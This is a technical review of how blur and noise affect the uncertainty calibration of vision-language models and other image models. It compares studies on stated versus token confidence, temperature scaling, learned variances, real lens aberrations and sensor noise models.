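Two of the paper's examples roughly fit the idea that noise adds false evidence while blur removes evidence. GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95 per cent confidence. At noise severity 3 it found nothing unusual on the sheep, with 100 per cent confidence, and at severity 4 it described a blue blanket, with 90 per cent. Claude named a bridge in Kyoto with 90 per cent confidence, and as blur increased it answered only "Kyoto, Japan", with 80, 75 and then 70 per cent. But at blur severity 4 it placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy, with 75 per cent. The examples use different models and questions, so they illustrate the idea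 but don't test it.

The models also did badly on uncorrupted images. On 13 counting questions, Borszukovszki and colleagues asked the models for a range that would contain the true number 95 per cent of the time. In most cases, fewer than 25 per cent of the ranges contained it, even on the original photographs.

### How refusals change the calibration error

Sometimes a model declined to answer because the picture was too damaged. Borszukovszki and colleagues left these cases out of both accuracy and ECE, since a refusal is neither right nor wrong. This is reasonable, but it means ECE at high severity covers a smaller and possibly easier set of questions.

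Suppose a model answers 36 questions about blurred images, gets 18 right, and states 85 per cent confidence every time. Its ECE is 0.35. If it instead refuses 12 of the questions it would have got wrong, it gets 18 of the remaining 24 right, or 75 per cent, and its ECE falls to 0.10, even though it still states 85 per cent confidence on those 24. If it refused 12 questions at random, its ECE would stay near 0.35.

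A refusal is useful to someone who would otherwise get a confident wrong answer, so the lower ECE is not just an accounting trick. But it makes blur and noise harder to compare. According to Borszukovszki and colleagues, the models recognised heavy blur more readily than noise, and sometimes took a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting, a style built from small dots of colour. (Elsewhere in the paper they credit GPT-4V with detecting Gaussian noise and no other corruption, which is hard to square with this.)

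GPT-4V refused far more blurred images than Claude and Gemini did, which probably explains part of why it had the lowest ECE under blur. Refusals are a weaker explanation for the small rise in ECE that Claude and Gemini showed on easy blurred images, because those models refused less often. Under noise, all three models refused easy questions at similar rates but had different ECEs.

### When stated confidence never moves

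Ferdous tested two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, whose token probabilities anyone can read. The task for each model was to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways, including motion blur and low light, each at three severities. The format required an answer, so refusals did not affect the results.

Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. SmolVLM gave a readable number in only one of 15 pilot attempts, so its results cover token confidence alone. The table shows Qwen's results. Its ECE columns come from a separate run and may not match the accuracies exactly.

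| Condition | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE after temperature scaling | Error-detection AUROC, stated | Error-detection AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur 1 | 1.00 | 0.099 | 0.012 | – | – |
| Motion blur 2 | 0.98 | 0.107 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur 3 | 0.93 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Low light 1 | 0.99 | 0.103 | 0.007 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
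| Low light 2 | 0.92 | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light 3 | 0.22 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

When a model states nearly the same confidence for every image, its ECE is roughly the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. On clean images the model was slightly underconfident, with a stated confidence of about 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.99. The strongest motion blur lowered accuracy to 0.93, closer to the stated confidence, which roughly halved the ECE even though the model's ratings had become no more informative. In severe low light, accuracy fell to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but the model still stated a confidence of 0.87.

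The low-light program behind that collapse multiplies brightness by 0.15 and also adds Gaussian noise, so the result does not isolate the effect of noise. Darkening shrinks contrast by the same factor, which makes any given amount of noise nearly seven times as strong relative to the picture. Darkening alone may do little harm. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that strong darkening lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 1.6 points on another set of questions, while even mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Noise is therefore a plausible cause of the collapse, but Ferdous's darkening may also have been more extreme than the darkening in that benchmark. Testing the darkening and the noise separately would show how much each contributes.

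The figure of 0.22 is uncertain. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up dated one day later, tested the same Qwen model with the same low-light settings and found an accuracy of 0.60. This time, Ferdous gave credit to replies that named the dish without the requested "Answer:" label. Stricter scoring may explain some of the earlier drop, but probably not all of the difference between the runs, because average accuracy over the 19 conditions fell slightly in the follow-up, from about 0.92 to 0.90. An accuracy of 0.60 at a stated confidence near 0.87 would still be serious overconfidence, with a gap of about 0.27 instead of 0.65.

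### Why temperature scaling made the worst case worse

Borszukovszki and colleagues suggested temperature scaling as a possible way to reduce overconfidence, and Ferdous tried it on Qwen's stated confidence. Qwen was underconfident on the clean images used for fitting, so the fitted temperature was 0.50. Because a temperature below 1 raises confidence, the scaling raised Qwen's confidence everywhere.

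For a single stated probability *p*, the usual formula is

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

where *T* is now the temperature. With *T* = 0.5, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. This almost matches the clean accuracy of 0.99, and ECE drops to 0.002. In severe low light the same formula turns 0.87 into about 0.98, while accuracy is still 0.22, so ECE climbs from 0.650 to 0.756. ECE also rose slightly under the strongest motion blur, for the same reason.

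Ferdous correctly explains the failure by saying that rescaling a near-constant number can't add information. The direction of the change matters too, since a temperature above 1 would have reduced the error in low light. It could not have removed the error, because the formula never takes 0.87 below 0.5, however high the temperature.

### Is token confidence any better?

In Ferdous's first study, token confidence was much better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, except in severe low light. Under the strongest motion blur, Qwen's token confidence had an error-detection AUROC of 0.96, against 0.57 for its stated confidence. These estimates are imprecise because the model made few mistakes. The figure of 0.92 for clean images is based on a single mistake in 100 answers, and the motion-blur figure on about seven mistakes.

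SmolVLM's results were less convincing. Under the strongest motion blur, its accuracy was 0.94 and its token AUROC was 0.68, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.40 to 0.94, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, while its average token confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.84.

The follow-up added a larger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, compressed to 4-bit precision. Its token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.98, and its stated confidence averaged 0.69. Ferdous also chose a confidence cut-off at which the model answered 90 per cent of clean images. With that cut-off, the model gave no wrong answers in any condition. It answered only 39 per cent of images in severe low light, as a model with useful confidence scores should. The smaller model at the same precision did worse, and with its cut-off it gave wrong answers on 12 per cent of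 all images under severe glare.

Other models of this size are not always so well calibrated. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested a newer related model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 2,000 clean photographs with open questions. Its token confidence was about 0.999 throughout, but only 55.6 per cent of its answers were right, which implies an ECE of about 0.44. Erol's blur test covers 100 images and measures only accuracy, but token confidence that stays near 1 on clean images is unlikely to help detect errors on blurred ones.

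One reason may be that the answer often depends very little on the relevant part of the picture. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region that a question was about and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Across six models and three sets of questions, the probabilities barely changed on 40 to 97 per cent of the samples. On a set of 83 such samples, a simple classifier could use the output of the model's image encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones 72 to 79 per cent of the time, yet the model's top token changed on only 2 to 11 per cent of them.

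When Zhang blurred the whole image, the probabilities of the one model tested almost always changed. Defocus or motion blur over a full photograph should therefore affect token confidence more than the local test suggests. Zhang did not add pixel noise, so the study doesn't show whether noise is more or less likely than blur to change the output.

A model's stated confidence may also depend little on its own description of the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the visual description that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before giving its confidence rating. The distribution of ratings hardly changed in roughly 64 to 73 per cent of cases, and this rose to about 70 to 79 per cent after training meant to improve calibration.

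### A study in which blur did the most damage

Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a different ranking in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions at five severities. Blur did more harm than any other family of corruption to answers that had been right on the clean image.

They used neither stated confidence nor ECE. For each question they took the model's probabilities for the answer options and calculated

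$$C = \bigl|\,\text{correct} - p_{\max}\bigr|$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the chosen option. A right answer at 0.9 scores 0.1 and a wrong one at 0.6 scores 0.6, so a corruption that causes this change adds 0.5. Their final score is the negative of the change in *C*, with an extra penalty if the model becomes worse aligned and more decisive at once, and a smaller reward if it improves while becoming less decisive.

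This score combines lost accuracy with poorly calibrated confidence. Over all models and corruptions, 23 per cent of the initially right answers became wrong, with an average score of −0.709. The 77 per cent that stayed right averaged −0.019. About nine tenths of the measured damage therefore came from answers that changed from right to wrong. Those answers also became less decisive on average. The finding about blur probably means mainly that blur caused more new mistakes. Noise could still have caused more confident mistakes.

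The choice of questions also makes blur look more harmful. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept those on which three small models changed their answers as corruption increased, while also selecting for variety. This left a larger share of questions about maps, charts and web pages, which often depend on small print and thin lines that blur erases. They present the set as a diagnostic tool and warn against using it to estimate how often such failures happen in general. The set is still far larger than the 65 questions used in the 2025 comparison of GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude, and the results are good evidence that noise is not worse than blur for every task.

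Matching noise and blur by difficulty removes much of the usual gap between their effects. In *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists set the strength of each type of damage to medical images. The lower level left the diagnostic features intact, and the higher level made diagnosis difficult but still possible. Nine commercial models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost an average of 3.1 points of accuracy under noise and 2.9 under blur and low resolution. The losses were 3.5 and 3.1 points for 21 open general models, and 2.7 and 2.9 points for ten medical models.

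Liu and colleagues measured confidence in a third way, by asking each question ten times and checking how much the answers agreed. With four options, nine identical answers and one different answer give a confidence of 0.77. By this measure, overconfidence grew as the damage became more severe. The method works with any model, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 1.

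### Late-2026 models

GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus are long outdated, and there appears to be no published test of how blur and noise affect the calibration of late-2026 models. Successors released before late 2026 cope better with noise on at least one task. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures and found that noise had a negligible effect on answer quality. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 on the clean figures, 88.9 when blur hid information that the context could supply, and 81.7 when the context could not supply it.

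The closest test of current models uses shrunken photographs rather than blurred or noisy ones. Online services often shrink a large photograph before the model receives it, which averages away fine detail much as blur does but adds no noise. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, with an extra option for saying that the image lacked the necessary detail. They sent each photograph both whole and cut into tiles, which preserve more detail. When a model answered correctly from the tiles but wrongly from the whole photograph, shrinking had most likely removed the necessary detail.

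| Model | Said it could not tell | Wrong with confidence of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 43% |

These percentages cover roughly 75 to 125 questions per model. Vohra and Xu also tested two OpenAI models, but the service rejected most of these photographs, leaving few answers to judge. All the models ran at a low reasoning level.

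The Claude and Gemini models both chose the "cannot tell" option about half the time. Otherwise they answered wrongly, the Claude models usually with low confidence and the Gemini models always with high confidence. Stated confidence can therefore respond to missing detail in some current models, whereas Qwen's stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The task also matters, since none of the Claude or Gemini models regularly claimed to have read printed codes that were far too small. Vohra and Xu suggest that this is because a code has to be read exactly, while a list of options always includes a plausible guess.

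## Models whose predicted uncertainty falls as blur grows

Many image models predict a quantity, such as the colour of a pixel or the speed of a fluid, instead of a label. They can also output a variance for each prediction, and a large variance means the true value may be far from the predicted one. Such a model is calibrated if ranges built from its variances contain the true value as often as they should. For example, if its errors are normally distributed, about 95 per cent of true values should lie within two standard deviations of the prediction.

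In a 2024 experiment on 3D scenes, predicted variance rose with pixel noise but fell with blur, even though blur made the predictions less accurate.

### How a network learns a variance

For an input *x*, the network outputs a mean μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). Training compares them with the correct value *y* and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)}\right]$$

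The second term of the loss penalises errors, but less where the predicted variance is large. The first term penalises large variances, so the network can't lower its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, point out that the network needs no uncertainty labels, because it learns the uncertainty from the same correct values as the mean.

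For a single prediction, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance σ² equals the squared error. For a group of inputs that the network can't tell apart, the best variance is their average squared error, which is about 0.01 if errors are typically about 0.1. Where the model can't reduce its error, it can therefore still lower the loss by raising the variance. *SuperF* (2025), which merges several low-resolution images into a sharper one, relies on this effect.

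These are errors on the training data, which may differ from errors in use. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes one resulting problem. A large network can fit its training values exactly, including their noise, and its predicted variance shrinks towards zero. The paper proposes fitting the variance on separate data. That wouldn't help if the separate data had the same fault as the training data, as the following example shows.

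Suppose a camera on a tripod takes many photographs of one-pixel stripes with brightness 0.2 and 0.8. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 scatters the values of a bright pixel around 0.8, so the best prediction is 0.8 with a variance of 0.01. If the photographs have the three-pixel blur from earlier instead of noise, that pixel has the value 0.4 in every photograph. The best prediction is then 0.4 with a variance near zero, even though the stripe's true brightness is 0.8.

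More photographs wouldn't correct the second prediction, because they would all have the same blur. The learned variance measures how much the training values scatter around the prediction, and blur can shift all of those values in the same direction without scattering them.

### 3D scenes built from noisy or blurred photographs

In *Sources of Uncertainty in 3D Scene Reconstruction*, Klasson, Mereu and colleagues (2024) studied programs that build a 3D model of a scene from photographs and then draw it from new viewpoints. One kind, a neural radiance field (NeRF), uses a network that gives the colour and density of every point in space. It computes each pixel's colour as a weighted sum of the colours along the pixel's line of sight. The other kind, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs.

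To get a variance from a NeRF, they used a method from Pan, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *ActiveNeRF*, which predicts a mean colour and a variance for each point. If point *i* has weight $w_i$ and variance $\beta_i$, the variance of the pixel is

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,\beta_i$$

Klasson and colleagues also gave each blob in Gaussian splatting a learned variance. In four other versions, they instead measured disagreement between predictions: an ensemble of five NeRFs, an ensemble of five splatting models, a NeRF with Monte Carlo dropout, and a NeRF with last-layer weights sampled from a normal distribution around the trained values.

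The experiments used nine real scenes, five outdoors and four indoors, with a tenth of the photographs kept for testing. Only the training photographs were corrupted, with Gaussian noise at scales of 0.1 and 0.2 or Gaussian blur with kernels 7 and 15 pixels wide. This reverses the usual set-up with CIFAR-10-C, where models train on clean images and are tested on corrupted ones.

The average predicted variance generally rose with noise and fell with blur, while image quality dropped under both for all six methods. Klasson and colleagues explain that blurred images vary less, so the methods become more certain about each pixel. As blur grew, two measures of the quality of the uncertainty got worse for every method:

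- The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) shows how well the variances rank the errors. It removes pixels in order of predicted variance and compares the remaining error with what the best possible order would leave.
- The area under the calibration error (AUCE) is the closest counterpart to ECE. It builds ranges at 100 confidence levels and averages the gap between the intended and actual share of true values inside them.

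The striped example explains the two methods whose loss includes a learned variance, but the other four don't use that loss. The variances of the two ensembles fell slightly under blur while their errors grew. A likely reason for the drop in variance is that five models trained on the same blurred photographs all learn the same blurred scene.

The rise in variance under noise is only partly reassuring, because a learned variance includes noise in the training photographs that the clean test photographs don't have. It can therefore rise even if the model renders the scene correctly. Contrary to the general trend, the NeRF ensemble's variance stayed about the same as noise increased. The ensemble was also less well calibrated under noise than the other methods.

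The low variance under blur might be right for predicting another blurred photograph from the same camera, since smoother images are easier to predict. Testing the models on both blurred and clean photographs would show how much of the calibration error comes from the mismatch between training and test images.

Kendall and Gal warn that a learned variance alone can't identify inputs unlike the training data. Klasson and colleagues tested this by training on views from one side of each scene and evaluating on views from the other. Pan and colleagues designed their variance to be large in unseen regions, but in this test the NeRF version assigned most of it to parts that the training photographs covered. The splatting version assigned high variance to the unseen parts.

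### Autoencoders that barely react to blur or noise

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and rebuilds the image from them. It gives each latent a mean and a standard deviation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises latents that move away from a prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an image contains no information, the VAE should return the prior, with standard deviations of 1.

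Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, checked whether this happens in VAEs with 20 latents trained on chest X-rays. They corrupted the test images in small steps, with blur up to a Gaussian kernel variance of 100 and noise up to a standard deviation of 2.5, where pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. They measured the model's uncertainty as the average standard deviation of the latents.

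The standard VAE's uncertainty stayed low and almost constant under both corruptions, even when the original X-ray was no longer recognisable. A modified version, the explaining-away VAE, became more uncertain as either corruption grew.

The modified version has one extra latent, *s*, which multiplies the whole output of the decoder, the part that rebuilds the image. It can account for a change in the overall strength of an image, so the other latents don't have to. When *s* is close to 0, the other latents hardly affect the rebuilt image, and the penalty pulls them back to the prior. For a simplified model with a linear decoder, Catoni and colleagues derive the variance of latent *j*:

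$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{1 + s^2 v_j / \sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}$$

Here $v_j$ is how strongly the latent affects the pixels and $\sigma_{\text{obs}}$ is the noise the model assumes in each pixel. If $v_j/\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2$ is 24, the standard deviation is 0.2 at *s* = 1, 0.38 at *s* = 0.5 and 0.90 at *s* = 0.1. A standard VAE has no *s*, which is equivalent to fixing *s* at 1, so in the linear model its uncertainty is the same for every image, however damaged. The networks trained on X-rays were not linear, but the standard VAE behaved much as the formula predicts.

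In the same analysis, *s* falls when an image has low contrast or differs from anything the decoder can rebuild. Blur reduces contrast, and noise adds patterns that the decoder can't produce. The noise test also reduced contrast, because Catoni and colleagues rescaled each noisy image to its original range of values. At the strongest setting, this rescaling would shrink the contrast of the X-ray itself to about a twentieth of its original level. Lost contrast may therefore explain part of the rise in uncertainty in the noise test.

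Catoni and colleagues also averaged all the images in a set of handwritten digits, producing a blurry shape that matches no single digit. The standard VAE's uncertainty for this image was 0.17, about the same as for a typical real digit. The explaining-away version's was 0.36, higher than for almost any real digit. Adding Monte Carlo dropout to the standard VAE did not fix the problem.

The explaining-away version's uncertainty rises with the corruption, as it should, but the X-ray test doesn't show that the model is calibrated. Catoni and colleagues report no error that grows with the corruption, so we can't check whether the uncertainty is the right size.

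### Predicting where a point has moved

Blur can raise predicted uncertainty when a model predicts a position rather than a colour. It makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so colours vary less but positions are harder to tell apart.

Image matching, which finds the same physical point in two photographs, is an example. *Semi-Dense Matching Uncertainty Is Not Just Local Confidence* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies matchers that first choose a coarse cell in the second photograph and then refine the position inside a small window. If the coarse choice is wrong, the true point may lie far outside the window. The paper therefore describes the error with two distributions, a narrow one for refinement errors and a wide one for wrong cells. The widths of both distributions come from the spread of the matcher's probabilities over candidate positions, rescaled to fit the real errors on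 200 pairs of photographs.

When Hoang and colleagues blurred the second photograph horizontally or vertically, the ellipses showing the predicted error widened mainly along the direction of the blur. This makes sense because a horizontal blur smears vertical edges, making their horizontal position uncertain, but leaves horizontal edges sharp. A single overall uncertainty score would not show this pattern.

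The blur test is only an illustration because it shows the ellipses without measured errors. The evidence from held-out photographs without added blur is stronger. The average gap between predicted and actual error was 7.8 pixels when the model included only refinement errors, and 1.6 pixels when it included both distributions. The model still ranked matches by reliability only weakly, with a correlation of 0.36 between predicted and actual error. Hoang and colleagues did not test pixel noise.

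Particle image velocimetry measures fluid flow by photographing small particles in the fluid twice and working out how far they moved. *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to estimate the uncertainty of a neural network's output. The first trains a second network to predict the error, with a loss much like the one above. The second measures how much the outputs of four networks differ, and the third measures how much one network's outputs differ across four rotated copies of the images.

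The table gives the change from uncorrupted images to the strongest corruption. Coverage is the share of errors that fall within the predicted range. Rank correlation is 1 if the places with the largest predicted uncertainty also have the largest errors, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Method | Coverage, noise | Rank correlation, noise | Coverage, blur | Rank correlation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
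| Second network | 0.90 to 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.28 | 1.00 to 0.98 | 0.88 to 0.20 |
| Four networks | 0.67 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.37 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.82 to −0.33 |
| Four rotations | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.47 to 0.43 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.38 to 0.01 |

Under blur, coverage stays almost perfect but the rank correlation falls sharply. The ranges are wide enough to contain nearly every error, but they no longer show where the large errors are. For the four networks, the correlation becomes negative, meaning that errors tend to be larger where the networks agree more. The 3D ensembles have the same weakness, which coverage alone would not reveal.

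The table can't show whether blur or noise is worse. The starting values for noise and blur should be equal, because both describe uncorrupted images from the same test set, but they differ widely. The strengths are also very unequal. If the noise variance of 10 refers to the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, it changes a typical pixel by only about 1 per cent of the range. The strongest blur has a standard deviation of 5 pixels, enough to merge particles that are usually only a few pixels across. (The paper is also unclear about whether the range is one or two standard deviations, so the ideal coverage could be either 68 or 95 per cent.)

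### Reading an uncertainty curve without an error curve

*6D Camera Relocalization in Ambiguous Scenes via Continuous Multimodal Inference* (2020) presents a model that estimates where a camera was from a single picture. As expected, the model's uncertainty rose as the test pictures became more blurred. Such a rise is often taken as a good sign, but the plot uses normalised values, so it shows only the direction of the change, not its size.

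Suppose blur raises a model's typical error from 0.1 to 1 metre. If its predicted standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.2 metres, that standard deviation is now five times too small. If it rises to 3 metres instead, it is three times too large. The curves of predicted standard deviation against blur could look identical in these two cases once each is normalised to run from 0 to 1.

A falling uncertainty curve is also ambiguous without an error curve to compare it with. The fall is correct if the errors fall too, as they might when the model only has to predict blurred images. In the 3D experiment it was a fault, because the errors against clean photographs grew. An error curve is unnecessary only where theory fixes the right answer, as it does for a VAE given an image with no information left in it. In that case, an uncertainty curve that stays far below 1 is enough to show a failure.

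For blur and noise, the most useful plot would show average predicted variance against average squared error, with one point for each strength of each corruption. Points below the diagonal would show overconfidence. If the blur points fell below it and the noise points did not, blur would harm that model's calibration more than noise, the opposite of the usual result for classifiers. Klasson and colleagues have released their code, so others could make this plot for 3D scenes.

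## Real lenses, sensors and changes of data source

Almost all the blur and noise in the experiments so far was simulated with short programs, using a disc of equal weights for an out-of-focus lens and independent random numbers for sensor noise. Real cameras differ from both models in known ways, and these differences might affect a network's confidence. Most of the evidence on real lenses is about accuracy, but a 2026 study of satellite images compares calibration under realistic sensor noise and motion blur.

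### How a real lens blurs

A lens turns each point of light into a small patch. The shape of that patch, the point spread function, is the kernel of the blur. In simple geometry, a perfect lens focused at the wrong distance produces a uniform disc. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, compared this disc with the blur of imperfect lenses.

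Real blur often has a direction. Astigmatism stretches the patch along one axis, and coma gives it a tail like a comet's. Real blur also depends on colour, because glass bends blue light more than red. In one example, white petals stay white under the disc kernel but gain reddish and bluish fringes under the lens kernels. Real blur can therefore add colours that the scene does not have, as well as remove information. The patch also usually grows and changes shape towards the edge of the frame, while the disc is the same everywhere.

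To compute these patches, Müller and colleagues start from the light wave as it leaves the lens. A perfect lens produces a smooth spherical wave, and an aberration shifts parts of that wave forwards or backwards by a distance *W*. They write *W* as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials $Z_n$, and get the point spread function *h* from a Fourier transform:

$$W = \lambda \sum_n A_n Z_n, \qquad h = \bigl|\,\mathcal{F}\{P\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i} W/\lambda}\}\bigr|^2$$

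Here λ is the wavelength, $A_n$ is the strength of each shape, and *P* is 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside it. One of the shapes is pure defocus, two are astigmatism and two are coma, so changing one $A_n$ changes only one flaw.

*Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) introduced the resulting test set, OpticsBench. It has four kinds of blur: astigmatism, coma, a three-lobed blur called trefoil, and defocus mixed with spherical aberration. Müller and colleagues adjusted the kernels at each of the five severities to closely match the standard disc in sharpness and effect on test charts. Differences in results should therefore come mainly from the shape and colour of the blur.

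### Rankings that change with the shape of the blur

Müller and colleagues ranked 72 ImageNet networks by accuracy under the disc blur at severity 4 and under each lens blur. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of network pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.21, so about 40% of pairs swapped order.

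Without the networks specially trained for robustness, tau was 0.36 for defocus with spherical aberration, 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.29 for trefoil and 0.06 for coma. So the order of two networks under the disc barely predicts their order under coma. Many of the networks have similar accuracies, so their order changes more easily, but the agreement is still weak for blurs of the same size.

A training experiment gave similar evidence. When Müller and colleagues trained a ResNeXt50 on images blurred with the lens kernels, its accuracy on OpticsBench at severity 3 rose by about 30 percentage points. The gain was smallest on the uniform disc, which was not among the training kernels.

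They also traced rays through published designs to simulate 100 real lenses, chosen from 718 to cover the full range of quality. Twelve networks averaged 81.0 per cent accuracy on clean photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, 67.8 per cent with the real lenses and 48.3 per cent on OpticsBench. The standard severities are therefore harsher than most real lenses, and Müller and colleagues describe the strongest kernels as an upper bound on the blur of a whole image. The ranking also changed, with a large vision transformer the most accurate of the twelve on OpticsBench but sixth with the real lenses.

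These lens results depend on an assumed pixel size, which sets how many pixels each patch covers. The simulation also leaves out sensor noise and the camera's image processing. Müller and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so we can't tell from their results whether a ranking by ECE would be more stable than one by accuracy.

### Blur from a car's windscreen

Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024), in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, measured calibration under simulated lens blur, focusing on the windscreen in front of a driving camera. Every windscreen has its own pattern of aberrations. The resulting blur was smaller than a pixel with older wide-angle cameras, but telephoto cameras, which capture the road far ahead, magnify it enough to matter.

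Their network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They used photographs taken without a windscreen and added blur with random amounts of defocus and two kinds of astigmatism, so three Zernike coefficients describe the blur of each image. The coefficients then help to set the temperature that corrects the network's confidence:

1. The network labels the pixels and, in a separate branch, estimates the three coefficients from the same image.
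2. A second network condenses the label scores for the whole image and adds the three coefficients to the result.
3. From these numbers it computes one temperature for the image.

They trained the second network to minimise a smoothed version of ECE, as SMART does.

Ordinary temperature scaling had no effect here because the best single temperature was 1.0. A version of the second network that used only the scores cut the calibration error by more than one percentage point. Adding the optical coefficients cut it by about another 0.025 points when the blur was moderate or strong, which is about a fortieth of the reduction from using the scores alone. This extra reduction was statistically significant over 11 training runs. On the sharpest images it was about 0.01 points and not significant.

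The coefficients may help so little because the network estimates them from the same image as the scores, which blur already changes. Wolf and colleagues argue that even a small gain matters at scale. For 10 million cars that each drive 200,000 kilometres, they calculate an extra safety margin of 500 million kilometres. But they get this figure by multiplying a calibration error by a distance, and calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, not the fraction of the distance over which a car is unsafe.

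As described earlier, SMART gives a blurred image and a noisy image the same temperature if their margins are equal. Information about the corruption could, in principle, fix this. Wolf and colleagues tested only blur, so their test had no noisy images to distinguish from blurred ones. If noise inflates confidence and blur does not, an estimate of the noise level might help more than their coefficients.

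In the same study, calibration was best at the training images' average level of blur. This affects how blur should be tested, because a network trained on blurred images can become worse calibrated when images get sharper.

Wolf and colleagues also found that the Strehl ratio predicted calibration error and accuracy better than a measure car makers often use, the contrast that survives at half the highest spatial frequency the sensor can record. The Strehl ratio adds up the surviving contrast over all frequencies and divides by the total for a perfect lens. Its rank correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.54 for the single-frequency measure. Under strong aberrations, contrast can fall to zero at one frequency and return at a finer one, much as the three-pixel average reversed the finest stripes. A check at one frequency can then miss most of the damage, so anyone who matches two blurs for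 strength should compare them over the whole spectrum.

### Photon noise and read noise

A camera sensor counts photons, and photons arrive at random. If a pixel receives 100 on average, the count varies with a standard deviation of 10, the square root of 100. This photon noise, also called shot noise, grows with brightness. The electronics add read noise when they convert the count into a digital value, and the size of this noise does not depend on brightness.

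The usual model combines the two. For a pixel of true brightness *x*, the recorded value is

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(\eta x)}{\eta} + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where η is the average number of photons at full brightness, σ is the strength of the read noise and ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The variance is *x*/η + σ².

Suppose η is 100 and σ is 0.02. A dark pixel with brightness 0.04 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.028, which is 71 per cent of its brightness. A bright pixel at 0.64 has a larger standard deviation, 0.082, but that is only 13 per cent of its brightness. The Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C would have the same standard deviation at both pixels.

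If a scene has a quarter of the light and the camera brightens the picture to compensate, the standard deviation of the photon noise doubles and that of the read noise quadruples. Read noise therefore dominates in very dim scenes, so Gaussian noise is a fair model for them and a worse one for well-lit scenes.

Processing inside the camera changes the noise again. Most colour sensors record one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. Many cameras then smooth the result. Both steps make the noise in adjacent pixels more alike. If noise does harm partly by breaking the correlations between neighbouring pixels, the noise in finished photographs should do less harm than independent noise of the same strength.

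### Noise and motion blur in satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this combined noise model to test the calibration of 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures. Eight are geospatial foundation models, large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images for use in many tasks. Seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one uses filters without any learning. Lehmann and colleagues left the encoders unchanged, trained a simple classifier on each one's output, and tested on four sets of labelled scenes.

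They damaged the test images with noise, motion blur and synthetic cloud, each at five severities. Each step up in noise simulated fewer photons and more read noise. The motion blur averaged each pixel with its horizontal neighbours over a width of 3, 5, 9, 15 or 21 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide. The cloud covered from about 20 per cent of the image to all of it. The table gives the average ECE for the two groups of pretrained encoders. On clean images, it was 0.03 for the satellite group and 0.04 for the photograph group.

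| Corruption | Encoders trained on | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
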